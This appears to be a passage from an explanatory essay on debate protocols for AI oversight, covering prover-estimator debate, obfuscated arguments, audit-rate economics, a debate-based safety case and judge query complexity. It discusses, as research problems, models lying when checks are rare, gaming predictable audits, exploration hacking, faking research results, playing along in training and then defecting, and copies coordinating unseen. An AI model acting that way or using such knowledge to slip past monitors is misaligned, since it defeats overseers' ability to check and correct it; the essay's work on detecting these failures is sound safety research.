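|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 100%, each study 100% | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Claim 20%, each study 30% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Claim 20%, each study 100% | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.62 |

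Bob loses least by telling the truth. The weights have to increase because Alice may lose points if Bob lies for several rounds, and the points she gains when he is finally caught must exceed that loss.

Now suppose that Alice makes a false claim and supports it with ten sub-claims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the claim a 0% chance of being true and each sub-claim a 90% chance. His estimates are consistent because he may make each one conditional on the earlier answers. He gives the first sub-claim 9/10, the second 8/9 if the first is true, and so on, until he gives the tenth no chance if the first nine are all true.

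Alice opens one of the ten sub-claims. If she says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so her average gain is zero. It is also zero if she says that 90% is too high. Bob wins without finding the flaw. In nine debates out of ten, the judge finds that the opened sub-claim is true. Alice would have won those debates under the 2018 rules, but here a true sub-claim is what Bob expected, so it is not evidence for her claim.

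A code reviewer can use the same approach. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe a proposed change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even the programmer may not know where they are. The reviewer can express a general doubt and leave the programmer to show, with tests, that the doubt is excessive.

### How far errors may grow

A dishonest Bob can exploit arguments in which every sub-claim must be true. If a conclusion needs 99 sub-claims and Bob gives each a 1% chance of being false, he can make the conclusion look 99% likely to be false. Alice can't catch him by checking any single estimate, because none is off by more than one percentage point.

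Stability limits this. A step in the argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the estimates for the sub-claims can cause an error of at most ρε in the claim above them. When all 99 sub-claims have to be true, ρ is 99. Under a majority rule, with all 99 true, a 1% doubt about each means Bob expects 0.99 of them to be false. The conclusion is overturned only if at least 50 are false at once, which has a probability of at most 0.99/50, or about 2%, so ρ is about 2. If only 50 of the 99 are true, changing one of those 50 answers overturns the conclusion, and ρ rises to 50. In the caffeine example, two of the three studies would have to fail, so ρ is 3/2, which is why each payment counted one and a half times as much as the last.

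The announcement described a stricter condition, under which errors had to shrink on the way up the tree. If Bob believed each sub-claim with 90% probability, for example, he should believe the claim above with about 95%. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper had an error, and the current version, from July 2026, allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ at each level.

Completeness, the first of the guarantee's two parts, requires that Alice know the correct answer to every sub-claim in her tree and that every step be ρ-stable. An honest Alice then earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.

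Soundness needs neither condition. For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob with limited computing power who keeps her average payoff below

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η.

Here η is a margin of error that Bob can reduce by doing more work. With ρ = 3/2 and d = 1, Alice earns 0.44 if she is honest and can expect at most 0.31 plus η if she lies on 30% of the questions. Lying therefore lowers her score even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes stability as a condition for usefulness but not for safety.

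The payoff also shows how much the protocol saves. In a tree of depth 9 with ρ = 2, honesty is worth at least 1/1,024, however many leaves the tree has. The margin η must be smaller than that for the difference to affect training, and Bob's work grows with 1/η². In a conjunctive tree with q = 5 and d = 6, ρ is 5 and the payoff falls to 1/78,125, which is lower than the 1 in 15,625 chance that a random descent finds a single false leaf.

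### Why the guarantee is an average

Bob's estimates only have to be good enough that Alice can't exploit their errors. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no questions on which neither debater can tell true answers from false ones, and "yes" is correct for 700 of them. If Bob gives "yes" a 70% probability every time, Alice can't beat him on average, even though his estimate is 30 percentage points too low whenever the answer is "yes" and 70 points too high whenever it is "no".

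The judge therefore doesn't always learn which debater was right. Alice's payoff is only imperfectly correlated with the truth. That may be enough to train her, because she learns from the average over many debates. The paper suggests that developers could also use her average payoff to check whether training has worked. But someone deciding whether to accept a single answer can't rely on that average. In 2026, researchers developed protocols with guarantees for individual questions.

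The proof that a suitable Bob exists starts with a Bob who considers all patterns of true and false sub-claims equally likely. Whenever Alice's behaviour reveals a difference between his estimates and the truth, the proof adjusts the estimates to reduce it. This kind of adjustment is called online gradient descent, and a standard result limits the number of corrections needed. The resulting Bob is a fairly small program that consults Alice's strategy at many points. He has to keep track of all 2^q patterns, so the width q must stay small. The number of patterns rises from 1,024 for ten sub-claims to more than a million for 20.

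Nobody can carry out this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. It proves only that such a Bob exists, and training would have to produce him some other way.

The proof fixes Alice's strategy first and then builds Bob from it, so it doesn't provide a single Bob who defeats every dishonest Alice. If Alice changed her strategy after Bob had settled on his, she might find errors in his estimates that she couldn't detect before. The corresponding solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. The paper therefore recommends several training updates for Bob after each update for Alice, so that he can adapt. An honest Alice, by contrast, can use the same strategy against any Bob.

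Alice also has no secrets from Bob in this model. A reader of the announcement asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the two debaters have access to the same heuristics, as copies of one model would. If Bob can also see Alice's reasoning or her context, she shouldn't be able to hide anything from him. The argument doesn't hold if Alice is a stronger or very different model.

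### Finding stable arguments

One way to make an argument stable is to support each leaf with many independent pieces of evidence and go by the majority. John von Neumann used this technique in the 1950s to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. Scientists check for similar robustness when they combine many studies and leave out one at a time to see whether the result changes.

This brings back a safety problem, because if the pieces of evidence aren't independent, the majority can be wrong and the revised argument may lead to a different answer from the original. The protocol can't detect this. For example, it counts five newspaper reports that rely on the same press release as five pieces of evidence, and a human judge would have to notice the common source.

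The requirement that Alice know all the answers also rules out translating a problem into algebra, much as the PCP theorem does, to find independent evidence. Irving explained in a reply under the announcement that, without the requirement, one could always find plenty of evidence this way. But this evidence would consist of claims that Alice couldn't evaluate.

Systematic bias in the judge is a separate problem. One reader imagined people who consistently rate gloomy claims as improbable and cheerful ones as probable. Alice could choose sub-claims on which the judge's opinions contradict each other, so that Bob would lose points whether he disagreed with the judge or with his own earlier estimates. Irving replied that debate speeds up an evaluation that people could in principle do in full by following every branch. He called it a big issue that if biased judgements would make the full evaluation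 unsafe, speeding it up may not help.

### Barnes's objection

Barnes, who had run the human trials in which the problem first appeared, also commented under the announcement. The technical work impressed her, but she didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break claims into parts. She found the paper's title a bit misleading.

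Jacob Pfau asked her why. He had co-authored *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which depends on a solution to the problem. He suggested that she might always have known that obfuscation threatens only completeness, in which case the result should still be news to most people familiar with the problem. Or she might have thought that proving a small Bob exists was too weak a result to matter in practice.

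Barnes replied that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from the 2020 post and that she had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness. An overseer can easily avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to do this without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same. She read the stability condition as excluding any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct.

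If an honest argument like the physics trees from 2020 depends on 30 leaves and Bob gives each a 96% chance of being correct, these small doubts together make the whole argument look unsound. An honest Alice can challenge any of these estimates as too low, but she gains only 0.04 when the judge agrees. The current version of the theorem admits such an argument with ρ = 30, but her guaranteed payoff shrinks by a factor of 30 at each level. The protocol thus protects the overseer from the obfuscated argument but doesn't provide a practical way to recognise the honest one.

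This largely answers Pfau's first suggestion. The protocol is sound against obfuscation when Bob has limited computing power, which is an advance over the earlier recursive protocols, in which a liar could win. But this doesn't show how often a true answer has an argument that the protocol can reward. Brown-Cohen and Irving had acknowledged in the announcement that their work doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice, and Irving agreed with Barnes's first comment.

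Barnes saw some grounds for hope. Obfuscation may be rare, as she thought it plausible that her recipe for building obfuscated arguments doesn't work for every claim, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. The honest debaters in her trials may also have used poor tactics, since they could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she thought it was easy to find things that a model knows but can't support with a compact, stable argument, such as how to translate between two languages it learned without ever seeing a translated text.

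Her second hope was for a protocol that can detect whether the debaters would know where to look for a flaw. In the debate about RSA-2048, the debaters can use mathematical concepts to judge quickly whether a step in the proof of the primality test is correct, but they have no similar way to find which interval contains a factor. A protocol that detected this difference could accept some long and fragile arguments because the debaters would have found any error in them.

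Irving and Barnes agreed that more experiments with people were needed. Irving thought that most experiments on scalable oversight since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscation. Barnes wanted experiments to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and to require those judges to reach the correct answer very reliably. She argued that showing a statistically significant improvement over a baseline takes many debates, which forces researchers to keep each one cheap and shallow.

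Pfau proposed a test of how often stable arguments exist. The debaters, but not the judge, see a textbook's proof of a theorem and debate whether it uses a certain other theorem. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics doesn't show which proof is in the textbook. The honest debater has to argue about which proof would be natural for a textbook, and Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

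## 2025: from checks in training to trust in deployed answers

A check that catches only a few false answers can teach a model to be honest if lying lowers the model's average reward. Prover-estimator debate relies on this, since its guarantee concerns an average payoff. The larger the penalty, the rarer the checks can be. Economists worked out this trade-off decades ago for crime and tax evasion.

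### When lying stops paying

Suppose a model gains a reward g whenever a false answer goes through, and nothing for an honest one. The overseer checks a share s of all answers, chosen at random, and opens one branch of each. If the answer is false, that branch exposes it with probability p, and the model then loses L instead of gaining g. The overseer therefore catches a false answer with probability s·p, and a lie earns (1 − s·p)·g − s·p·L on average. Lying loses when

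s·p·L > (1 − s·p)·g.

With s = 1% and p = 1/4, the overseer catches one lie in 400 on average. The model gains g about 399 times for each time it loses L, so L must exceed 399g to deter lying.

The share of answers checked is s, while p depends on the argument behind an answer and on how the overseer picks the branch. In the conjunctive tree with 15,625 leaves and one false leaf, a random descent reaches the false leaf with probability p = 1/15,625. Even an overseer who checked every answer would need a penalty of more than 15,624 times the gain, and one who checked 1% of answers would need a penalty of more than about 1.6 million times the gain.

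The best way to spend a fixed number of checks depends on their purpose. Suppose the overseer can afford 100 leaf judgements for 10,000 answers, and each opened branch independently exposes a false answer with probability 1/4:

| Use of 100 judgements | Chance of catching any given lie | Penalty must exceed | Chance of exposing a false answer that is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One branch in each of 100 answers | 0.25% | 399 g | 25% |
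| Ten branches in each of 10 answers | 0.094% | 1,059 g | 94% |

For training, it is better to spread judgements across many answers than to check several branches of one, because checking a second branch is wasted if the first has already exposed the lie. But someone who has to rely on one particular answer would rather have ten of its branches checked.

The calculation goes back to Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which assumes people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. In Becker's formula, a caught offender pays the penalty but keeps the gain, which would raise the multiple from 399 to 400. A legal reference article on FindLaw gives the version used here, in which a caught offender gains nothing.

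If the overseer halves the number of checks and doubles the penalty, the expected penalty stays the same, so offenders who care only about averages would behave as before. Because checks cost money, the cheapest policy would be very rare checks with enormous penalties. But Becker reports that judges commonly believe the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity. In his model, this means offenders like taking risks.

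An overseer can use rewards as well as penalties. In *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, Mookherjee and Png (1989) study a tax authority that can find out a person's true income only at a cost. They show that in very general circumstances it should audit some tax returns at random and reward the people it finds to have been truthful. An overseer could likewise pay a bonus b whenever the opened branch contains no error. A liar misses this bonus only when the check exposes the lie, so the condition in the example becomes L + b > 399 g, and each unit of bonus replaces a unit of penalty.

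Honesty may also take more work than lying. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) includes the cost of producing each report in a similar condition for language-model agents. If an honest answer costs c more than a false one, the required penalty rises to 399 g + 400 c. (The paper's own inequality has the two costs the wrong way round, as its formulas for the payoffs show.)

### Why rare, heavy penalties may fail

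Becker's offender can weigh a punishment he has never received, but training changes a model only through the rewards it actually gets. If a model gives 300,000 answers in training and lies in 1% of them, it tells 3,000 lies. An overseer that catches one lie in 400 penalizes seven or eight of them and rewards the rest. Those few penalties may be large enough to give lying a lower average reward than honesty, but a rare kind of lie may never be penalized.

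Christiano discusses this delay in *Handling adversarial errors*. If a model gets feedback on a random 1% of its decisions, it makes about 100 bad decisions for every one that the feedback corrects. With p = 1/4, it makes about 400.

Christiano's example is a model that must say whether the number of primes up to 8,000 is odd or even. The overseer checks by random descent, halving the range until a single number is left. If the model's only mistake is to think that 1 is prime, its final answer is always wrong, but the descent reaches the number 1 only once in 8,000 attempts. The model therefore gives about 8,000 wrong answers before this one mistake is corrected. Christiano concludes that the overseer needs a way to direct the model's attention to the cases most likely to surprise it.

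Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested the trade-off between audit frequency and severity by training small language models with a flawed automatic reward and auditing some of the answers. An audit replaced the flawed reward with a more reliable one and added a penalty if the flawed reward had overrated the answer by more than a set tolerance. They varied the audit rate and adjusted the penalty to keep the product of the two constant. Raising the rate from 2% to 20% improved the models' win rate with AI judges by about four percentage points, while rare, severe audits did barely better than none.

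Becker's calculation predicts no difference between these policies for an offender who cares only about averages. But in this experiment, the models that were audited frequently also received the more reliable reward more often, so the timing of the fines may not explain all of the improvement.

Developers also usually keep rewards within a fixed range. If rewards run from −1 to 1 and an honest answer earns 0, the penalty can't exceed 1. If checks catch one lie in 400, they deter only lies that gain less than 1/399, or about 0.0025. To deter lies that gain more, the overseer has to check more answers or find a protocol with a higher p.

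### Checks a model can predict

The condition assumes that the model can't influence which answers the overseer checks. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses a model that reports how much each of several factors affected its decision, such as whom to hire. If the auditor is more likely to check factors that the model rates as more important, the model's best strategy is to report that none mattered. The paper's remedy is to guarantee a minimum chance of a check, whatever the model reports. An overseer who mostly checks long or confident answers might similarly teach a model to be brief or vague.

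Wang and colleagues found a first sign of such evasion. When they audited only answers above a threshold of suspicion, slightly more answers than expected fell just below it. Random audits were as effective per audit as targeted audits.

An auditor may also adapt. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model a "solver" that may misbehave and an auditor that pays for each check and earns a reward for each catch. At the point where neither can gain by changing its behaviour,

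- the audit rate is the solver's gain from misbehaving, divided by the difference between its rewards for passing and failing an audit;
- the share of good answers is the auditor's reward for a catch minus the cost of an audit, divided by the reward for a catch plus the penalty for a false alarm.

Suppose the solver gains 1 by misbehaving and loses 10 by failing an audit instead of passing it. The auditor gains 10 for a catch, loses 1 for each audit and loses nothing for a false alarm. These rewards balance when the auditor checks 10% of answers and 90% of answers are good. If the solver's loss rises to 100, the auditor has less reason to check, so the audit rate falls to 1% while the share of good answers stays at 90%. Agarwal and colleagues found that this balance isn't stable in general, so they adjust the rewards throughout training. An overseer can also avoid the problem by fixing the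 share s in advance and keeping to it.

An average value of p can hide lies that no check exposes. If the overseer exposes half of the lies about facts but none of the lies about the model's own reasons, p averages 1/4 when the two kinds are equally common. A model that can tell the two kinds apart has no reason to give up the second. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion (2025)* raises this concern about training in which human raters use a lie detector that reads the model's internal activity. The model's best strategy is still to deceive whenever the detector misses the lie and the rater prefers the false answer.

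The largest predictable gap in checking may come when training ends. Christiano imagines a training process that selects models for good performance and happens to select one with a kind of survival instinct. The model performs well while its survival depends on it, and may behave differently afterwards. Ziegler told Filan in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022) that even a perfect training signal doesn't rule this out, because a system can play along perfectly in training and then fail.

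### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what it would take to rely on debate after training. A safety case is the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe for a particular use. The paper considers an AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research, where the main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

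The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, on a task that would take people one or two weeks. It sends back a research paper, and the company resets the data centre. The argument that this is safe has four key claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
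3. During deployment, its error rate doesn't rise above a somewhat higher limit ε.
4. With an error rate of at most ε, the agent can't cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim fails if the model deliberately avoids high-reward strategies so that training never reinforces them, which is called exploration hacking. A debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it, and its rewards would level off as if it had nothing left to learn. Buhl and colleagues know of no robust way to rule this out. One of their ideas is to sample many attempts from a trusted model and use the best to estimate how much reward the agent should be able to earn.

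To support the second claim, the sketch compares debate with a process that would be far too large to run. This process explores every branch of the argument and has a human judge, or a model that imitates one, decide each path. Debate has to give nearly the same answers as this process, and the answers have to be mostly true. Obfuscated arguments are the main threat to the first requirement. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to deal with them, so it also needs stable arguments.

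Whether the full process gives true answers depends on the people who judge the leaves. Their random errors should cancel out during training, but shared biases won't. If most judges reject a certain kind of true statement, further training will only make the model better at denying it. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They suggest testing judges in fields such as mathematics, where the answers can be verified, but success there may not carry over to other questions.

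Trust in the deployed agent's answers depends on continued training. While the company uses the agent, debates still evaluate every answer and action, and the company regularly retrains the agent with the same rewards. The agent can therefore never expect a period without checks. Its error rate may still rise for a while when the work changes. Suppose it gets 1% of familiar questions wrong, but a new kind of question makes up 5% of its work and it gets 40% of those wrong. Its overall error rate is then about 3% until retraining corrects the problem, so ε must be at least that high.

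In this scheme, s is 100%. Every answer is debated, although each debate opens only one path. A company that debated only 1% of answers would need 100 times as many answers to collect the same feedback, and the agent could make many more mistakes in the meantime.

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every mistake does as much harm as possible and ask how many mistakes successful sabotage would require. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in one run and gets 1% of them wrong on average, or ten mistakes. If mistakes occur independently, the chance of successful sabotage is less than one in a million when it requires 30 mistakes and about 54% when it requires ten.

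It matters a great deal here whether errors are independent, because an agent that made no mistakes in 29 runs and 300 in the next would also have an average error rate of 1%. Retraining the agent during the run might prevent this, and resetting the data centre makes it harder for the agent to coordinate across runs. Buhl and colleagues also warn that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating. They don't think anyone can make a strong safety argument along these lines with current techniques.

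### Cheap mistakes and ruinous ones

The fourth claim depends on a distinction from Christiano's *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021). A situation is low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters little, so people care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

Suppose a model answers a million routine questions about refunds each year. A correct answer saves the company $2, and a wrong one costs $10 to fix. With an error rate of 1%, the model saves $1.98 million and its mistakes cost $100,000. The company can conclude that the model is worth using without knowing which 10,000 answers were wrong, as long as someone can correct the mistakes later.

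Christiano's formal goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a fully aligned model, within a constant multiple of

ρ·k·√T,

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the delay before the model can learn from a decision, and T is the number of decisions. With ρ = $10, k = 100 and a constant of 1, the limit is $1 million after a million decisions, or $1 per decision. After 100 million decisions, it is $10 million, or 10 cents per decision. The average loss shrinks because the model keeps learning from its mistakes. Mathematicians have proved such a limit only for simpler learning problems, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks.

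The limit also assumes a perfect reward. If training on imperfect rewards leaves an error rate of ε′, Buhl and colleagues add a term ρ·ε′·T. With ε′ = 1%, this raises the limit by 10 cents per decision, an amount that doesn't shrink however long the model runs. Christiano also warns that a system can do harm even when the stakes are low. If people can't understand what it is doing, thousands of small changes can make the situation worse without any one of them looking serious.

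Now suppose a model approves 1,000 changes a day to the safety controls of a power grid, and a single wrong approval could cause irreparable damage. Even if the model errs once in a million decisions, 10,000 times less often than the refund model, the chance of at least one error in a year is about 31%. To bring that chance below 1%, the error rate would have to be lower than about one in 36 million. Retraining can't undo the damage, and a random check of 1% of decisions would probably miss the wrong approval.

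*Learning with Catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people aren't willing to let it happen even once. Ordinary learning can't reliably prevent such events without strong assumptions about the situations the model will meet. Christiano proposes looking for failures before the model acts. An adversary invents situations meant to make the model fail, and the model trains on the ones that do. It starts the real task only after the adversary has failed many times in a row. As in debate, finding no problem is reassuring only if the opponent could have found one that was there. Christiano doesn't think this method can work on its own.

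Buhl and colleagues include a similar precaution for the agent's research papers. A version of the model trained to check the papers debates each one several times, and the company uses a paper only if it passes every debate. If each debate independently exposed a false paper with probability 1/4, 17 debates would reduce the chance of accepting it to less than 1%. But if each debate also wrongly rejected 2% of sound papers, the company would lose about 29% of them. If the debaters can't find a paper's flaw, the debates aren't independent, and holding more of them doesn't help expose it.

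## 2026: how many checks are enough

Whether random checks deter lying, or justify trust in one answer, depends on p, the chance that opening one branch exposes a false answer. Assuming a value for p, such as 1/4, is easier than telling which arguments have it. In three theoretical papers from 2026, the amount a judge has to inspect ranges from a single step to as many judgements as the tree has leaves. It depends on what the debaters know and how easily a few wrong sub-claims can overturn the conclusion.

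### The judge's reading, in bits

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the judge's effort in bits read. The debate query complexity of a problem is the smallest number of bits a judge can read and still always reach the right verdict, provided the honest debater plays perfectly. These bits can come from the question or the debaters' statements, and the debate itself can be any length.

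Their main tool is the step challenge, which the 2023 protocols for debaters with limited computation also use. The problem is written as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. One kind of gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The last gate outputs the answer. Suppose Alice claims the answer is 0 and Bob claims it is 1. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob then names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs, or points to the last gate if Alice has written 1 there.

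The judge reads the number of the gate Bob named, which takes log₂(size) bits, where the size is the number of gates. Three more bits give Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs. The total is

log₂(size) + 3.

If the true answer is 1, Alice can't fill in every gate correctly and still end with 0, so there is always an error for Bob to name. If the true answer is 0, she can fill in every gate correctly, and then any gate he names will be correct.

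A circuit with 2^20 gates (about a million) takes 23 bits, and one with 2^40 gates (about a trillion) takes 43. The judge checks one gate in both cases, and the extra 20 bits are needed only because the gate's number is longer.

For shallow circuits, the debaters can instead walk back from the last gate to the input, taking turns choosing the path. The judge reads one bit per level and one bit of the input, which is 21 bits for a circuit with 20 levels and 1,001 for one with 1,000 levels. If the 1,000-level circuit had a million gates, the step challenge would still take only 23 bits.

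### Checking the judge's own work

The 2018 theorem guaranteed a fast judge for every problem in PSPACE, but that judge might have to read the whole debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reduce the reading by applying the step challenge to the judge's own computation. After the debate, Alice writes out the computation the judge would use to reach a verdict, and Bob names a wrong gate in it. If the question has 1,000 bits and the judge's computation takes 1,000³ gates, or a billion, the judge reads only 33 bits.

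In general, the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the question's length n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this is possible for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" means the judge may use a table prepared in advance for each question length, as long as the table isn't too long.

The proof in the other direction works by counting the places a judge could look. Each bit the judge reads can determine where it looks next, so a judge who reads ℓ bits can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different places. If ℓ grows no faster than log n, the number of places grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The debaters can then leave out every round the judge could never look at, and a table of manageable size can hold the judge's full instructions. This leaves an ordinary debate with a fast judge, which can only decide problems in PSPACE/poly.

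The same count shows that a judge needs at least log₂ n bits if the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question. To learn whether a million-bit string contains an odd number of 1s, the judge needs at least 20 bits, and the step challenge uses 23.

A judge who chooses at random where to look gains little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that even a judge who may be wrong a third of the time needs to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits for an n-bit question, or 17 for a million-bit one. For each bit, they take two versions of the question that differ only there and have opposite answers. The same debate can fit both versions, with Alice playing honestly for one and Bob for the other. A judge who doesn't look at that bit gives the same verdict on both versions and is wrong about one of them. With fewer than log₂ n − 3 bits, the judge can reach less than an eighth of the question, so this happens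 for most pairs. In the PCP theorem, the verifier needs only a constant number of bits because only bits of the proof are counted, and the verifier can also read the whole question.

### What the bit count leaves out

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. That figure is the logarithm of the input's length and leaves out the circuit's size. Their formula gives 43 bits for a million-bit problem with 2^40 gates. If the judge's computation in a PSPACE debate grows with the cube of the input's length, a million-bit question takes about 63 bits.

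The judge has little to read in any of these cases, but the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. For a circuit with 2^40 gates, Alice has to write down about a trillion values, and Bob has to find the wrong one. Computers can do this, but in the hardest PSPACE problems, the debaters could need exponentially many steps to work out what to say. If Bob can't find the only wrong gate and names one at random, he has a 1 in 2^40 chance of picking it. If he misses, the judge reads 43 bits, finds nothing wrong, and accepts a false answer.

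A gate also follows a fixed rule, so nobody can disagree about its correct value. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens to the count when debaters have limited computing power or the computation includes questions of human judgement.

### How Bob should draw

Li and colleagues designed their protocol for a Bob who doesn't know which sub-claims are false. He makes a random descent, choosing each sub-claim with a probability he calculates from the aggregator and Alice's answers, rather than giving every sub-claim the same chance.

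Suppose a claim about a drug holds if a trial assigned patients properly at random and at least two of three clinics saw an improvement. Alice says all four sub-claims are true. One wrong answer about the random assignment would overturn her conclusion, but it would take two about the clinics. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing all of Alice's answers in it would change the conclusion. The smallest sensitive blocks here are the random assignment on its own and any two of the clinics.

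Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of at least 0. He makes the total weight as small as possible while ensuring that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. This minimum is the fractional block sensitivity ρ, which is equivalent to the measure of stability in prover-estimator debate. Finding ρ is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. In the example, the random assignment gets a weight of 1 and each clinic gets 1/2, so ρ = 2.5.

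He then opens each sub-claim with probability tᵢ/ρ, which is 40% for the random assignment and 20% for each clinic. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, he has at least a 40% chance of opening a wrong answer. If he instead gave all four sub-claims equal probability, and only the random assignment was false, he would have only a 25% chance of opening it.

Bob can't do better than 40%, because Alice can also choose her lies at random. Suppose she lies about the random assignment 40% of the time and about each of the three pairs of clinics 20% of the time. Each clinic belongs to two pairs, so Bob has a 40% chance of finding a wrong answer whichever of the four he opens. In general, the best weights for Bob and the best mixture of lies for Alice give the same number, 1/ρ.

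The weights also provide an equivalent of random descent for arguments that need only one good reason out of several, which Barnes had lacked. If Alice says that exactly one of 99 reasons holds, her conclusion depends on that reason alone, so ρ = 1 and Bob always opens it. If she says that none of them holds, any single mistake would overturn her conclusion, so ρ = 99. Under this aggregator, a "yes" can therefore take much less checking than a "no".

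### One round, and the chance of catching a lie

Alice starts by answering the main question. Everyone has agreed on the aggregator and on an upper limit for ρ. Each round then has three steps:

1. Alice breaks the current claim into q sub-claims and answers each one. Her answers must lead, under the aggregator, to the answer she has already given for the current claim. Otherwise she loses.
2. Bob calculates ρ from her answers. If it exceeds the limit, she loses.
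3. Bob draws a sub-claim using the weights, and it becomes the current claim.

After d rounds, the human judge answers the leaf they have reached. Alice wins if she gave the same answer.

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong, and let B be the set of sub-claims she answered wrongly. B can't be empty, because a wrong answer always has a wrong answer beneath it. Reversing her answers in B makes all of them correct, which changes the conclusion from wrong to right. B is therefore a sensitive block, so its weights add up to at least 1. All the weights add up to at most the limit ρ, so Bob draws a sub-claim from B with probability at least 1/ρ.

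If he does, the next round again starts with a wrong answer, and the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, the chance that Alice has either broken a rule or reached a leaf she answered wrongly is at least

1/ρ × 1/ρ × … × 1/ρ = ρ^(−d).

Bob doesn't need to know any correct answers, and Alice needs to know only the answers to the sub-claims she offers along the opened path. With three rounds of 99 sub-claims each, she needs 297 answers, although the full tree has 970,299 leaves.

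The bound holds for each question, whereas prover-estimator debate limits Alice's payoff only on average. It also holds for one fixed strategy for Bob, so he doesn't need to keep adapting to Alice. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. An overseer who wants to rely on a particular answer can repeat the descent until the chance of missing a lie is small enough.

### Ninety-nine papers

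Suppose again that a claim stands if most of 99 papers support it, and that Alice reports 66 in support. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those reports are wrong. Bob therefore gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17 and the others 0, so

ρ = 66/17 ≈ 3.88.

Li and colleagues round the shares in this example and arrive at ρ = 4.

Now suppose that whether a paper supports the claim depends on 99 further judgements, each of which depends on 99 more, and that at every level two-thirds of Alice's answers agree with the answer above them. One descent through the three levels has at least a (17/66)³ chance, or about 1.7%, of catching a false top answer. With 174 independent descents, the chance that at least one catches it is at least 95%, since (1 − 0.0171)^174 is just under 0.05.

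The number of descents depends heavily on the margin:

| Alice's answers at each step | ρ | Chance of catching a lie in one descent of depth 3 | Descents for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, all 99 agree | 1.98 | 12.9% | 22 |
| Majority rule, 66 agree | 3.88 | 1.7% | 174 |
| Majority rule, 50 agree | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 374,000 |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

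The first three rows have the same number of leaves and the same aggregator. When all 99 sub-claims must be true, ρ^d equals the number of leaves, and Bob's procedure reduces to an ordinary random descent.

After 174 clean descents, the overseer has good evidence that the top answer is right. Some of the unopened leaves may well still be wrong, as long as there are too few to change the result.

### The rule against sensitive arguments

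The limit on ρ stops Alice from hiding a lie behind a narrow margin, such as 50 papers to 49. If n papers support the claim, ρ is n/(n − 49), so a limit of 4 requires at least 66 supporting papers, while a limit of 10 would require at least 55.

Alice also loses if she truthfully reports 60 papers under a limit of 4. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction. They argue that one should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgement at each step but depends on every piece of evidence. An honest Alice with 60 papers has to find another way to support her claim, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that one exists.

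Some honest arguments are conjunctive because of their subject. A proof needs every step, and a contract can fail because of one clause. The limit on ρ doesn't necessarily exclude them. If Alice splits a proof with about a million steps by repeated halving, ρ is only 2 at each of the 20 levels, well below a limit of 4. But ρ^d is then 2^20, so one descent has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding a single wrong step. Depth has to be limited too, because the amount of work depends on both ρ and depth.

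### Why no better sampling exists

The limit that Li and colleagues prove for sampling a conjunctive tree is one case of a more general bound. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker, who may talk to Alice and choose each question in the light of earlier answers. If ρ is at least a certain value at every step, m questions about the leaves can raise the checker's chance of telling a true argument from some false one by at most m/ρ^d. A checker who is wrong at most a share ε of the time, whether the argument is true or false, therefore needs

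m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^d.

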